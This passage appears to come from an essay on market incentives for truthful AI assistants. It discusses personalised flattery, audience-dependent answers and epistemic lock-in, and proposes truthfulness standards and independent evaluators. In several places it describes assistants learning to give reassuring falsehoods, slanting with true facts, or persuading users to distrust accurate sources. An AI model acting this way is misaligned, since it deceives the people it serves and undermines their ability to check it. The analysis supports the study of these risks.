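Personalisation weakens the protection that careful buyers give everyone else. Unlike a greengrocer, an assistant can often tell from a few messages whether it is talking to a pharmacist. If pharmacists give low ratings to wrong answers about drugs while other people give high ratings to reassuring ones, an assistant trained on those ratings could learn to give each group what it prefers, even if the company never planned to deceive anyone. Pharmacists would then recommend the assistant based on the excellent answers they get, to people who will get worse ones.

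Companies that earn money from users' attention have a further reason to please them, because a sympathetic answer may prolong a conversation that a short, correct one might end. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) warns that training systems to win clicks could lead them to produce falsehoods that serve this goal, perhaps without the developers knowing. Charging for subscriptions doesn't remove the incentive to please, since a subscriber who feels criticised can cancel. Naveed and Fain note that even users who ask for truthfulness may prefer something else when they use an assistant.

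The most pessimistic possibility is *epistemic lock-in*, in which people come to rely on assistants that protect their existing beliefs and stop trusting anything that could correct them. In one speculative scenario, left-wing and right-wing users each have an assistant that shares their outlook. Independent tests show that a third assistant is more accurate, but few people care, and the partisan assistants become good at persuading their users to distrust it.

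This could start without any propaganda if users reason like Gentzkow and Shapiro's accuracy-seeking reader. Suppose a user is 95% sure of each of three political claims and doesn't know whether her assistant is the strong one from before, which is right 95% of the time, or the weak one, which is right 60% of the time. If it contradicts her on all three claims, and she treats them as unrelated, she should lower her estimate that it is the strong one from 50% to about 1%. If a tester then announces that this assistant is the most accurate, she may well conclude that the tester is unreliable too. L isn't fixed, because users follow accuracy information only if they trust whoever provides it.

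She would be less dismissive if she considered where her opinions came from. If she learnt all three from the same commentator, they may all be wrong together. If she assumes they are either all right or all wrong, she should lower her estimate only to about 38%. Lock-in therefore depends partly on people overestimating how independent their own beliefs are.

Some evidence goes against the pessimistic view. Before each decision, Conlon and Schwardmann asked participants whether they wanted to discuss it with a chatbot or save the conversation for a later decision. They were more likely to want the chatbot for complex decisions and those with a right answer, and less likely for moral ones. They didn't seek it out for decisions where it pushed people's choices further apart. The ordinary chatbot also did more to bring opposing choices closer together among people who used AI at least weekly.

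This suggests that people mostly turn to AI for help with things they find difficult, which should limit the demand for pure reassurance. But the experiment used short conversations about mostly impersonal decisions, and Conlon and Schwardmann expect that flattery could do more harm on questions that involve people's identity or pride. Lock-in would develop on those questions over months or years, so the experiment couldn't have detected it.

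### Standards and independent evaluators

If users can't reliably reward truthfulness, someone else might. Evans and colleagues propose standards for what AI systems may assert. They distinguish an *honest* system, which states only what it believes, from a *truthful* one, which states only what is true. They would judge systems by truthfulness, partly because people can check whether a statement is true without knowing what the AI believes. Rewarding honesty alone could also produce systems that come to believe convenient falsehoods.

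Since no system can be right every time, the standard would forbid only *negligent falsehoods*, which are false statements that AI systems of the day should have identified as unacceptably likely to be false. An assistant that repeated a new and widely believed scientific mistake might pass, while one that invented a drug dose would fail. The standard could become stricter as AI improved.

Certification bodies would apply it by testing systems before release or in use, and adjudication bodies would apply it by ruling on particular statements when someone challenged them. Companies could set up these bodies themselves, or governments could require them. Certification would mainly raise L, by giving users something simple to follow. Penalties for negligent falsehoods would work more like the liability in the credence-goods experiments, because they would affect a company even if its users never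 noticed the errors.

But a standard for individual statements would miss most slanting, just as Arena's fact check does. Both newspapers in the unemployment example would pass. A strict rule against false statements could even make slanting more effective, if users trusted certified assistants more and companies learnt to please users by choosing which true statements the assistants make.

*What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), from the research organisation Forethought, proposes measures that would catch more of this. Independent evaluators would report what share of an assistant's statements are clearly true, debatable or clearly false. They would also check whether it contradicts itself when talking to different audiences, and whether it becomes more evasive when a question touches its developer's interests. The check for contradictions addresses personalisation directly,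 since an evaluator could pose as a pharmacist and then as a worried patient, and compare the answers.

Its most useful proposal is to test people instead of the assistant's statements. People would discuss a topic with an assistant, and evaluators would then see whether they answer questions about it better or worse. An assistant that misled people with true facts would do badly on this test, even if it did well on a fact check. Although the test would be slow and expensive, and works only for questions with known answers, it measures what users need.

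Forethought also suggests a law against paying companies to make their assistants favour the payer. Such a law would deal with the sponsored drug recommendations even if competition didn't. Forethought is less enthusiastic about laws against false statements, which could be useful if courts applied them only to blatant cases but very harmful if governments used them to push a political agenda.

The main objection to all these proposals is that an evaluator may be biased too. Evans and colleagues warn that political interests could capture the institutions and use them for censorship or propaganda, or that official answers could become entrenched, making mistakes difficult to correct. To reduce these risks, they would let AI systems propose unconventional theories and would keep adjudicators from relying too heavily on past rulings. If the evaluator is an industry body, it may also depend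 on money from the companies it certifies.

Even an evaluator free of political and commercial pressure would want the public to think it reliable. By Gentzkow and Shapiro's reasoning, this would tempt it to favour assistants that say what the public already believes. Evaluators can resist this more easily if they publish their questions and evidence, so that specialists can check verdicts that most people can't.

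Forethought proposes having several evaluators with different political affiliations. People would probably follow the one whose views they like, much as they choose newspapers. But if evaluators from opposing sides agreed that an assistant had invented a court case or a drug dose, that would be hard to dismiss as bias. They would often disagree on contested political questions, but "debatable" would usually be the right verdict on those anyway.

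Forethought argues that people are more willing to support a strong method for finding the truth while they expect it to confirm their beliefs, and may oppose it once they learn that it will contradict them. That is a reason to set up evaluators early, before people know whether their favourite assistant will do badly.
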